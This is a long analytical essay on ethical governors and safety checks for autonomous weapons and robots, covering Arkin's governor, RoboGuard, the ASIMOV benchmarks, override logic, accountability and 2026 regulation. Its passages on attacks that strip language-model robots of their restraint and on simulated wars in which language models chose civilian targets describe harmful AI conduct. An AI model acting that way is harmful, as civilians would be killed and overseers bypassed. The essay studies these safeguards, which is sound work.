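Ravichandran and colleagues call RoboGuard efficient because producing one attack takes 15 requests and several times as many tokens as RoboGuard uses. That comparison matters for security, but the safety of a person in front of the robot depends on how many seconds a check takes, and the paper measures efficiency in requests and tokens. If a check took two seconds, a robot moving at one metre a second would travel two metres under constraints based on an outdated map. RoboGuard is therefore suited to checking plans, but the robot also needs a faster system to brake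 when someone steps in front of it.

### Blocks that leave the robot in danger

Whether a robot can stop safely depends on where it is. One rule that the o1 model wrote for a self-driving car made it stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, which could cause a collision from behind. The handwritten rule instead adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Two of the eight driving scenarios began with the car stopped behind an obstacle and unable to get past it, and in one of these it was in the fast lane. The handwritten rules resolved both scenarios.

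In theory, shielding handles this problem best because its calculation excludes any state from which no safe action remains. The other designs do not guarantee that the robot will always have a safe action. If RoboGuard rejects a plan, the robot receives constraints but no route to safety. Suppose smoke fills a corridor and the only exit leads past a person. Constraints against being in hazardous areas and approaching people could then forbid both staying and leaving. None of the safe tasks in RoboGuard's tests required the robot to escape from danger, so the perfect score does not show how it would handle such cases.

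Doing nothing can also endanger the person the robot is meant to help, as in the GRACE example. The rule language of De Sanctis and colleagues partly addresses this by letting a developer set a deadline for an obligation and specify what the robot must do if it misses the deadline, such as calling a nurse if a patient has not responded within a minute. The fallback needs as much testing as the original rule, since the robot will use it when something has already gone wrong.

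## What have simulated engagements shown?

The RoboGuard and AgentSpec papers give failure rates from dozens or hundreds of trials. The 2009 report on Arkin's governor, which was built to restrain weapons, describes demonstrations but gives no error rates.

### The 2009 tests as evidence

Arkin's group put the simulated drone through a series of situations in MissionLab and described two in detail, the cemetery and the convoy. The tests were meant to find out whether the governor was feasible, and they showed that it was by demonstrating that its parts work together. Assertions about the surroundings reached the rules, a prohibition stopped an attack, and the estimator moved a bomb's release position away from a hospital.

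The simulated engagements can't show how often the governor would be wrong, because the group gave it few chances to make a mistake. The group chose the scenarios, made up the weapon figures and the table of tolerated harm, and had the drone identify its targets confidently. Even the taxi beside the convoy was "clearly identified". A harder test would include a van that might be an ambulance, or a clinic too new to be on the map.

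A count of blocked attacks would be hard to interpret because it depends on how often the controller proposes something forbidden, and this controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. The designers expected a deployed robot to have a better-behaved controller. It would send the governor fewer violations, but perhaps less obvious ones.

The tests also provide little evidence about harm. The estimator predicted casualties from its table of blast radii, and the report describes no separate simulation of the bomb's effects that could have shown those predictions to be wrong.

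### What a clean record can show

Suppose the group had run many more scenarios and the governor had never permitted a forbidden attack. Let p be the true chance of a violation on each run. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For small n, the exact formula is p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

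| Runs with no violation | Highest violation rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Two clean runs therefore rule out almost no failure rates, and it takes 300 clean runs to bound the rate at 1%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a fleet of drones whose controllers proposed 2,000 forbidden attacks over a campaign could carry out 20 of them.

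The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the drone will meet. Running the cemetery scenario 300 times with nothing changed amounts to one run. The designers picked the scenarios for the 2009 tests rather than sampling them at random, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to those tests.

Only runs on which the governor could have failed should count towards the sample size, n. If a drone flies 3,000 missions, its controller proposes a forbidden attack on 30 of them, and the governor blocks all 30, the results bound the governor's failure rate at 10%, not 0.1%.

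By the same formula, the 750 correct results from De Sanctis and colleagues' care-robot system imply an error rate below about 0.4%. This figure covers only errors in applying the rules when the system's facts are already correct.

### Checking the orders before the mission

The Ethical Control project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, led by Don Brutzman, does much of its checking before a vehicle sets out. It focuses on unmanned vehicles at sea, which may be out of contact with their operators for long periods. A commander writes the mission as a series of goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, and each ending leads to another goal or to the end of the mission. Constraints limit what the vehicle may do, for example by requiring a person's permission before it uses force. Because the orders are in a structured language, software can check them for gaps and contradictions.

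The researchers developed the method on a few standard example missions. In one, unmanned vehicles look for a sailor who has fallen overboard. In others, they track a lifeboat, respond to pirates seizing a merchant ship, or deal with deceptive electronic signals around a hospital ship.

This kind of validation covers the orders and the logic that carries them out. It can show that every path through a mission leads to a defined next step and that a simulated vehicle follows it. It doesn't measure how often a vehicle will misidentify what it detects. In the hospital ship mission, the orders can correctly forbid an attack on a hospital ship, but the vehicle may still mistake the ship's signals for a warship's. Requiring a person's permission helps if that person has another way to identify the ship.

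### ASIMOV: measuring readiness

DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced seven contracts that December for ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme to build benchmarks for autonomous weapons. DARPA stresses that the programme builds neither weapons nor the software to control them. The contracts went to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales.

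The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to operate in it. A drone that harms nobody in a market town gives stronger evidence of readiness than one that does so in an empty desert. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the idea to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s still widely used to judge how mature a technology is. T. J. Klausutis, who managed the programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

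#### The method from Arkin, Wagner and Lockheed Martin

Arkin has returned to his convoy for this work. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a method that two of them developed at Lockheed Martin with the two academics. It combines three assessments:

- Ethical difficulty is a property of the mission. Testers score it before any simulation begins.
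- Ethical capability is a property of the weapon system. Testers score it from documents about the system's design, abilities and earlier testing, also in advance.
- Ethical activity is what the system does in simulation, so the score can change from one scenario to the next.

The testers organize the evidence in a graph of claims. The top claim is that the system acts ethically, which nobody can prove directly. The claims below it are that the system satisfies the Pentagon's five principles for artificial intelligence, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The testers keep breaking these down until they reach claims they can settle with an observation in the simulator.

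The system then receives an Autonomy Readiness Level for each principle. Level 0 means the proposed use is illegal, level 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. A letter can record something beyond what the law requires, such as an A for double intention.

Their example mission is the convoy, with the same hospital, apartment building and taxi. A generator would produce many variants, and the simulator would record what the drone did in each. This would fix one weakness of the 2009 test, for which the group described only one arrangement of the buildings.

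Arkin and colleagues report no results, and they do not publish the function that turns the three assessments into a level. How that function treats capability matters, because if good documentation can offset bad behaviour in the simulator, a drone that bombs the taxi needlessly could still score well. It is also unclear what a 20% improvement in legality would mean. A system can halve its expected civilian casualties, but it either observes or breaks the duty of distinction in each attack.

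Another problem is that they define proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective needs. A test based on this definition could pass an attack that uses the least force possible but still causes excessive civilian harm.

#### REBAR's drone and the bystanders

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents results from tests of a simulated quadrotor that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports what it finds. The 215 test configurations varied the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and the density and distance of civilians. DARPA funded the work, and the team includes people from Kitware and Duality Robotics, which are partners in ASIMOV according to Duality AI (2025).

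The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets with civilian bystanders nearby, even in configurations rated as easy in the benchmark. Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

The drone's conditions for engaging a target help explain this result. They cover the confidence of the detection, the number of viewpoints and whether the label stays the same from one camera frame to the next. The published list includes no condition about bystanders, and Diller and colleagues describe no governor. A governor could add a rule against marking a target when a civilian is close by, and rerunning the same 215 configurations would show how much the rule helped.

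REBAR's simulator also lets testers replace the drone's camera software with perfect information about the scene or with deliberately degraded information, an option the 2009 tests needed. If the drone still marks targets near bystanders when it has perfect information, the fault is in its reasoning.

The scoring is harder to defend. Each observation has a difficulty, and the benchmark scores a group of observations at the lowest difficulty among those that the drone passed. It reports the share passed separately, as confidence. In the paper's worked example, there are three observations:

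| | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 80 | Difficulty 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Passed | Passed | Passed | 30 | 100% |
| Second run | Failed | Passed | Passed | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

If the drone had passed everything twice, its score would have been 30, but failing the easiest observation raised the average to 40. Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate, and anyone who reads both numbers can see what happened. But a buyer who ranks drones by score alone would rank this one higher because it failed.

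The benchmark rates a configuration's difficulty by its easiest factor. In the paper's sample table for detecting vehicles, a flight through the heaviest rain with no fog would receive the lowest difficulty rating. This avoids crediting a drone for difficulty it may not have faced, but some configurations rated easy may not have been easy.

#### Weights that reverse a ranking

A benchmark that measures several ethical qualities has to combine them. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) tried to calculate the weight of each quality from the test data, so that nobody has to intervene while the simulations run. They are at the University of New South Wales, and the US Defense Department partly funded them.

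One example compares two operational scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first averages 15 points for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10. The weapon is better suited to the scenario with the higher weighted total.

| How the weights are calculated | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
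| From the spread of the data | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| From the gap between the data and an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| From differences between the attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below 6/13, or about 46%. None of these weights measures how much anyone thinks proportionality matters. The 0.93 arises because the expert's expectations differed slightly from the data on proportionality and barely differed on force protection.

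Akay and colleagues also argue that an attribute should count for less if it varies little. Their example is casualties, which would receive less weight if they were high in every scenario. This weighting is reasonable for telling scenarios apart, but it would be a dangerous way to decide whether to use the weapon at all. The data were 1,200 draws from a statistical distribution that stood in for a simulator, so the paper demonstrates the arithmetic and not the behaviour of any weapon.

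#### Choosing which cases to run

Simulations take time, so testers want to run the informative ones. In *SEED-SET*, Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a method for choosing them. They work at MIT and Saab, which also have a joint team in ASIMOV, according to Saab. Their examples are civilian and include a power grid, fire rescue by drones and traffic routing.

The method uses two statistical models. One predicts measurable results, such as fire damage, from the details of a scenario. The other predicts which of two results a stakeholder would prefer, with the language model GPT-4o answering on the stakeholder's behalf. The software then picks the next scenario by combining how informative it is likely to be with how highly the stakeholder is likely to rate the result. The method found up to twice as many of the best test cases as the comparison methods.

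A tester looking for governor failures would have to describe preferences so that the failures ranked highest. The 3/n bound would not apply to the results either. If software searches for hard cases and finds ten failures in 100 runs, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 10%, but by an unknown amount. A thorough programme would need a targeted search to find faults and a random sample to estimate how often they occur.

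### Language models that choose targets

Researchers have also run simulated wars in which language models pick the targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, adapting an experiment by Rivera and colleagues on whether models escalate a crisis.

Each run has six fictional nations, all controlled by copies of the same model, and starts just after one nation has launched a surprise attack on another. On each of 14 days, every nation chooses up to three actions from a list of 30 and can also send messages. The list includes peace talks, patrols and sanctions, as well as five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. The model then summarises the consequences in response to a separate prompt, and the next day begins. Drinkall ran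 each model 30 times, with ten runs each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for 90 runs in total.

He used four measures:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per run.
- The dual-use target rate is the same count for dual-use targets.
- The mean simulated casualty value is the average number of deaths assigned to each civilian or dual-use strike.
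- The maximum value takes the deadliest such strike in each run and averages across runs.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models chose civilian targets, which would break the rule of distinction if a person approved the strikes. With so few runs, the differences between models in civilian strikes are uncertain, and only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically significant. Civilian strikes were also a small share of the models' actions. Six nations with three actions a day can take 252 actions in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1 aimed at civilians in about 1.4% of its opportunities.

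The models struck civilians more often as the simulated wars went on. An average of 2.5% of runs included a civilian strike on each of the first four days, compared with 25.3% on each of the last five. Gemini-2.5 chose no civilian targets in the first four days of its 30 runs, a total of 120 simulated days, but did so on 12.7% of the last five days. A short test would have missed this change, and the 3/n formula would have understated the later risk because it assumes that later days are like the early ones.

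#### What the casualty values measure

The average casualty value per strike was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. The models were not shown the casualty values behind these averages, which Drinkall treats as a measure of each model's tolerance for civilian harm. In the list of actions, a strike on a refugee camp is described as causing "extensive civilian harm", with no number of deaths. Drinkall assigned the values afterwards by averaging the deaths in the three deadliest comparable attacks he found in a database of conflicts since 2015. One attack with 471 deaths raises the value for a hospital to 210, although the median of the three is 100.

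An average per strike can also mislead. A model that bombed one hospital would score 210, while a model that bombed 50 bridges would score 5 despite causing 250 deaths. The study's main table and appendix also disagree on two labels. The table lists 86 deaths for a refugee camp and 64 for a commercial airport, while the appendix lists 86 for a school and 64 for a refugee camp. The list of actions includes a school but no airport.

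The study's biggest omission for this subject is that it assigns no casualty value to military targets, so it records no civilian harm when a model bombs a command bunker under a crowded street. It therefore measures attacks on civilian and dual-use targets but not ordinary collateral damage, which Arkin's estimator was designed to predict.

#### No governor

The prompts contained no rules of engagement, and no other software checked the actions the models chose. Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

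A governor could have prevented every civilian strike with a single rule, because the list names each target. That would prove very little, since the hard part in a real war is knowing that a building is a hospital. It would be more useful to find out what the models do after the governor blocks a strike. They might turn to peace talks, or they might bomb the power station that supplies the hospital. To apply a rule for dual-use targets, the governor would need data on what the military uses the power station for and how many civilians depend on it.

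Drinkall also describes a study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful orders and counted refusals. Refusals depend on the model's own restraint, which RoboGuard's tests showed an attacker can easily remove. None of these experiments shows whether a governor would work on a language model that directs weapons.

### A fair test of a governor

A fair test would put the same drone through the same encounters with the governor on and off. In a hypothetical example, a tester draws 1,000 encounters at random from a description of where the drone will operate, with a realistic share of civilians. Each encounter runs twice with the same people, weather and sensor noise. The simulator stores everyone's true identity, but the drone receives only noisy sensor data.

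In 400 of the encounters, the controller proposes an attack. A panel of military lawyers, who see the true facts, judges 100 of these attacks forbidden and 300 permitted. The panel has to work independently of the governor's database, because otherwise a rule missing from it, such as one that protects a surrendering soldier in an open field, could never show up as an error.

| Invented results | Governor off | Governor on |
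|---|---|---|
| Forbidden attacks carried out | 100 | 15 |
| Permitted attacks carried out | 300 | 270 |
| Simulated civilian casualties | 210 | 48 |

The governor missed 15 of 100 forbidden proposals, a missed-violation rate of 15%, and made 30 needless blocks. The rate excludes encounters in which the governor had nothing to stop. A manufacturer could advertise a rate of 1.5% by including them and dividing by all 1,000 encounters. With only 100 forbidden proposals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.

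The governor did better than blocking attacks at random. It blocked 115 of the 400 proposed attacks, including 85 that were forbidden, while a random choice of 115 would have stopped about 29 forbidden attacks. The tester should also compare the governor with a simple rule, such as blocking every attack with an unidentified person within a fixed distance. If that rule does as well, the governor's extra complexity isn't justified.

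The next step is to run the encounters again with perfect perception. If missed violations fall from 15 to two, most of the failures came from errors in the drone's perception, which better rules would not prevent. The remaining two point to a gap in the rules or a fault in the software.

The test must count encounters and not cycles of the software. If the controller repeats a blocked proposal, the governor has to be right every time. With a 15% chance of a miss on each cycle and independent errors, a forbidden attack would get through within five cycles 56% of the time:

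1 − 0.85<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.56

In practice, the same mistake tends to recur from one moment to the next, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a governor that looks safe on single proposals may be much less safe when a controller makes repeated proposals.

Finally, the tester compares the harm that the estimator predicted with the harm in the simulator, which should use a separate model of blast and of people's movements:

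| Attacks carried out with the governor on (invented) | Predicted casualties | Simulated casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 270 permitted | 18 | 15 |
| 15 forbidden | 2 | 33 |
| All 285 | 20 | 48 |

For the permitted attacks, the estimator slightly overestimated the harm. Almost all of the unexpected harm came from the 15 attacks that the governor should have stopped but allowed because it misidentified who was there, so a better blast model would barely change the total. The tester should also check the predictions attack by attack, since in the total, a forecast of six casualties where nobody is hurt would cancel out a forecast of none where six people are hurt.

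These counts are for one setting of the certainty threshold τ. A stricter setting might cut the missed violations to six but raise the needless blocks to 96, and a commander would have to decide whether that was worth it. Whoever chooses the setting should do so before the final test and then run that test on new encounters, because good results on the 1,000 encounters used to tune τ are little evidence of how it will perform on others.

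## Who controls the governor, and does any rule require one?

A governor could do well in a fair test and still protect nobody in a war, because the force that owns the drone also decides which rules the governor contains and whether to switch it on. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that a clash of interests makes the comparison with Watt's governor "dangerously misleading". In outline, the argument goes like this:

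1. A steam engine's owner wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast damages machinery and does its job badly.
2. A military robot's designer and operator want it to win, and a rule that protects civilians can get in the way.
3. The same people write the governor's rules, set its thresholds and control its switch.
4. The people who could weaken the governor therefore have a reason to do so, and it cannot effectively control the robot.

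The first premise is roughly right about factory owners but not about everyone who ran a steam engine. Crews on nineteenth-century steamboats sometimes tied down the safety valve to go faster, although they would be the first to die if the boiler burst. That weakens the contrast with steam, but it makes Matthias's worry more plausible.

The second premise holds only for some violations. No commander gains from bombing a school that an old record lists as a barracks, so nobody has a reason to disable a governor that would prevent it. The conflict arises when a rule protects a target that the commander wants to attack, as in the cemetery scenario. Arkin and colleagues took that scenario from a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, a decision it made without any software to stop it from attacking.

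People who weaken a governor also run risks. If a commander orders it switched off and then kills civilians unlawfully, the order is evidence against him, and an army can discipline a soldier who tampers with the governor. Armies also have their own reasons to limit civilian harm. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that breaking the laws of war can lead to war-crimes charges, damage soldiers' morale and make local people more hostile.

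These replies are most convincing when the concern is a lone operator loosening the rules. Commanders discipline their subordinates, so discipline does little when the order to loosen the rules comes from the top. Prosecution often depends on a force investigating its own people. An army's interest in sparing civilians also varies with its leaders, as the Pentagon's cuts to its civilian-protection staff showed.

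Still, Matthias goes too far in concluding that the clash of interests makes effective control impossible. A governor could catch mistakes, and outside scrutiny could make deliberate violations riskier. But a good test result is no evidence that a force will leave the governor alone once it becomes inconvenient. Vanderelst and Winfield also found, in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, that a small change to an ethical robot's program could make it competitive or aggressive.

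Matthias also objects that a governor treats ethics as correcting departures from a reference action, and so leaves out conscience and dissent. A robot with Arkin's rules can refuse an order only for a reason somebody has already written down, whereas a soldier can object to an order that every rule allows. He is also concerned that engineers who write moral rules into weapons end up regulating war out of public view. Armed forces often keep their rules of engagement secret, so they would probably keep a governor's database secret too.

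### Arkin's safeguards

Arkin's group designed the responsibility advisor to make people commit themselves before they use a lethal robot. In the partly finished prototype, preparing a mission takes five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
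3. The advisor displays each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator has to accept the obligations one by one.
4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

In a first test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios. One was the cemetery, and the other came from video of an Apache helicopter crew that shot three insurgents, killing two, before the pilot received an order to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times. This tested the software but not its effect on people, who may click through a screen they have seen on 50 earlier missions. The group was still testing whether advised users follow the law more closely than unadvised ones.

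#### Overrides

During a mission, the operator can overrule the governor. The operator can stop an attack immediately, without giving a reason. Allowing an attack that the governor has blocked takes much longer. The advisor lists each rule the attack would break and why, and the operator must tick off each one. Two people must then authorise the override separately, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, the design treats the robot as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode the governor are responsible for what the robot does.

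Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overrides that allow a blocked attack. They suggest it may be wise to leave such overrides out of the design, so that the robot could err only by failing to fire.

The published logic combines the governor's decision G with the operator's override O:

Permission to fire = G XOR O

XOR, or exclusive or, is true when exactly one of the two is true:

| Governor permits the attack | Operator overrides | Robot may fire |
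|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

This formula is dangerous if an override stays on from one cycle to the next. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a truck and the operator overrides it to stop the robot firing. The truck then drives up to a hospital, so the governor changes its answer to no. The override is still on, and exactly one of the two values is now true, so the emergency stop has become permission to fire. The prototype may have avoided this by clearing each override after use, and the design does require different confirmations for the two kinds. Separate controls would remove the problem:

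Permission to fire = (G OR allow) AND NOT stop

A stop then holds whatever the governor decides afterwards.

The two-person rule protects against one person's error or malice, but it is less useful when an operator and a superior want the same target, because both can approve it. Notifying lawyers is a better answer to Matthias because it involves people with less to gain from the attack. But the message goes out only after the override, and Arkin and colleagues do not specify which international authorities would receive it or what they could do.

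#### Changing the rules

The two-person rule applies to overrides. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* sets lighter conditions for changing the rules in the governor's long-term memory. The developer must take responsibility for the wording of each new rule, normally after verification and testing, and operators must receive notice of any change and accept it in writing.

This protects overrides more strongly than database edits, even though an override suspends the cemetery rule for only one attack and an edit could remove it from every mission. The numbers need protection too, because if someone raised a convoy's military necessity from 2 to 5, the prototype's table would permit high civilian harm without any override. A safer design would require independent approval for every change that lets the robot do more, including changes to its thresholds, and keep a record that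 the operating unit cannot alter.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

When two people override the governor, Arkin's design makes clear who is responsible. It is harder to say who answers for an unlawful attack that the governor permitted. Arkin and colleagues trace responsibility back to the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because they controlled its beliefs. Which of them that means depends on the fault:

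| Fault | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| An unlawful rule of engagement | The officer who wrote it |
| A lawful rule with an error in its logical form | The developer who translated it and whoever tested it |
| A mission beyond the robot's abilities | The operator and the commander who approved it |
| An unforeseeable error in the perception software | Perhaps nobody |

Sparrow uses cases like the last one to argue against fully autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots*, he argued that someone must be responsible for a possible war crime, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what such a robot decided. Arkin and colleagues reply that people can settle responsibility in advance if the robot follows explicit rules. In support, they quote Matthias, who wrote in 2004 that people can check and correct a machine's facts and rules as long as it stores them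 as symbols. For the same reason, they kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical components.

That reply covers the governor's rules but not the source of its facts. If a neural network labels a farmer as a combatant, an investigator can read every rule the governor applied and still not know why the network produced that label. The operator's typed name can help prove that the operator knew the rules, but it cannot make an error foreseeable or give the operator control over it.

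Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack. Prosecutors are therefore unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while it is out of contact. The state would still be responsible, but a finding against it would not send anyone to prison. He proposes enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

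The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a draft international text for recognising that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and added that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. A court would still have to decide which person is responsible. A governor could help by storing the evidence it received and the rules it applied, but the record would have to reach someone before the drone was lost or, for an exploding drone, before impact.

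### What armed forces have done with the idea

Arkin heard little from the Pentagon about his prototypes after he delivered them, though he was somewhat encouraged that its officials kept talking to him. His more recent work with Lockheed Martin concerns readiness benchmarks, not a governor for a weapon in service.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, revived a similar idea in 2026. In an interview with The Guardian, reported by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, he called for drones with a "moral code" and argued that artificial intelligence could make more ethical decisions than people under the stress of combat. The operator would set priorities for six moral variables, and the drone would follow them during its mission. A person would supervise the drone without approving each strike, which Omand calls being "on the loop".

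Adjustable settings would bring the conflict of interest Matthias describes into every mission, because the person who wants the target destroyed would also decide how much each moral concern counts. A fixed legal minimum that no operator could lower would limit the effect of that conflict. Above that minimum, adjustable priorities make sense, since a mission over a town calls for more caution than one over open sea.

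Chris Cole, director of Drone Wars UK, dismissed the proposal as pointless and dangerous. He told The Guardian that artificial intelligence processes data but cannot make judgements, such as recognising civilians or weighing their deaths against military advantage. These familiar objections about distinction and proportionality would apply even if nobody abused the settings.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, told RTVI that a moral code for machines is technically feasible and that software would probably follow the laws of war better than people have. But he has no doubt that people would switch the code off when they wanted to. Both are predictions, but the second is close to Matthias's objection, even though Kozyulin accepts most of Arkin's hypothesis.

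#### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Human operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. According to the L.A. Times article *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots*, artificial intelligence alone "appeared" to have guided it to its final target, which its own system "most likely" selected. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the drone had no antenna for human piloting and carried a powerful computer with pretrained target categories.

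Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds details from press reports. The operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, and forensic analysis showed that it had no link to the operators in flight. It steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

The missing link is strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone when it crashed. The evidence about its target is weaker, because it hit the building first. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's headline is therefore stronger than the "most likely" in the newspaper's account. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) cautions that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack.

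According to the L.A. Times, the three people were apparently the first non-combatants killed by autonomous weapons. Such weapons may have killed soldiers earlier. Press reports that rely on a Ukrainian drone maker and an official say that about two years before, in a single test by Ukraine, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut.

Arkin's governor would probably not have saved the people in Zaporizhzhia. It stops a drone from releasing a weapon and lets the drone fly on. A drone that is itself the bomb has to come down somewhere, and this one apparently crashed without making a decision that a governor could have checked. A safe way to abort the flight, such as disarming the warhead, might have helped more. People chose the target, a gas station, before launch, and that choice also needs explaining because a gas station is a civilian object unless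 it serves a military purpose.

No fielded weapon is publicly known to have an ethical governor that checks each attack against the laws of war, though one could exist in secret. Some weapons have simpler limits, such as a fixed area in which they may attack, but these do not amount to an ethical governor.

### What current rules require

No major rule or proposal requires an ethical governor. Most of them require human judgement, and some also call for limits on what the weapon can do:

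| Rule or proposal | Status | Human judgement | Built-in constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, January 2023 edition | Binding inside the US military | Required at "appropriate levels" | Limits on time and place |
| UK requirement that people choose targets | Under review in June 2026 | Required | Not required |
| Red Cross proposals, August 2026 | Proposals for a treaty | Required | Limits on the types of target |
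| Geneva experts' text, 2026 | Agreed, but without legal force | Required | Predictable and reliable behaviour |
| Geneva review conference, November 2026 | Agreement to keep working | No new requirement | No new requirement |

#### The United States and Britain

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some kinds of weapon are exempt, and the review can be waived for urgent military need.

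The directive comes closest to requiring a governor in its rule that weapons must complete attacks within the time and area their commanders intended, and must otherwise break off or ask the operator. Software that tracks time and location could enforce those limits without any rules about hospitals or surrender. The directive also requires realistic testing. A good governor might help a weapon pass, but a developer could satisfy the reviewers in another way.

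British officials are considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." That argument is about speed and competition, and it leaves open what would restrain the weapon instead. If Britain removes the requirement without adding a technical one, a strike could go ahead without a person or a governor checking the target.

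#### The Red Cross and the United Nations

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, jointly called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for the Geneva talks, which take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). One clause would ban weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. Another would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

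The second restriction excludes objects that become targets only because of how they are used. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon could hit the bus after it has regained its protection. The same restriction would have excluded the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, even if the Russian army had been using them.

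A designer could build these limits into a weapon's list of targets, with or without a separate governor. The limits would also make the governor's task much easier, because a weapon that may attack only tanks and warships would not need to identify whether a person is surrendering. It could still kill civilians near a tank, so someone would have to predict and weigh that harm. The ICRC wants human judgement and control over autonomous weapons in addition to these limits.

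Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. A lawyer could argue that the duty to take all feasible precautions requires a force to use a governor if evidence shows that it reduces civilian harm without unacceptable drawbacks, but nobody has produced that evidence yet.

#### The Geneva conference

The governmental experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The ICRC's summary of the July draft says it would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also called for human judgement and control, testing in realistic and variable conditions, and weapons that behave predictably and whose operation people can trace and explain. Readable rules could help a developer make a weapon predictable, traceable and explainable, but the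 perception software would have to meet the same requirements.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds a gap in the experts' final report, which covers human control before and during deployment. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone, only the control people exercised before launch remains. An onboard governor would be most useful then, because no operator can intervene, but it would also be hardest to check afterwards, because the drone could not transmit its sensor data.

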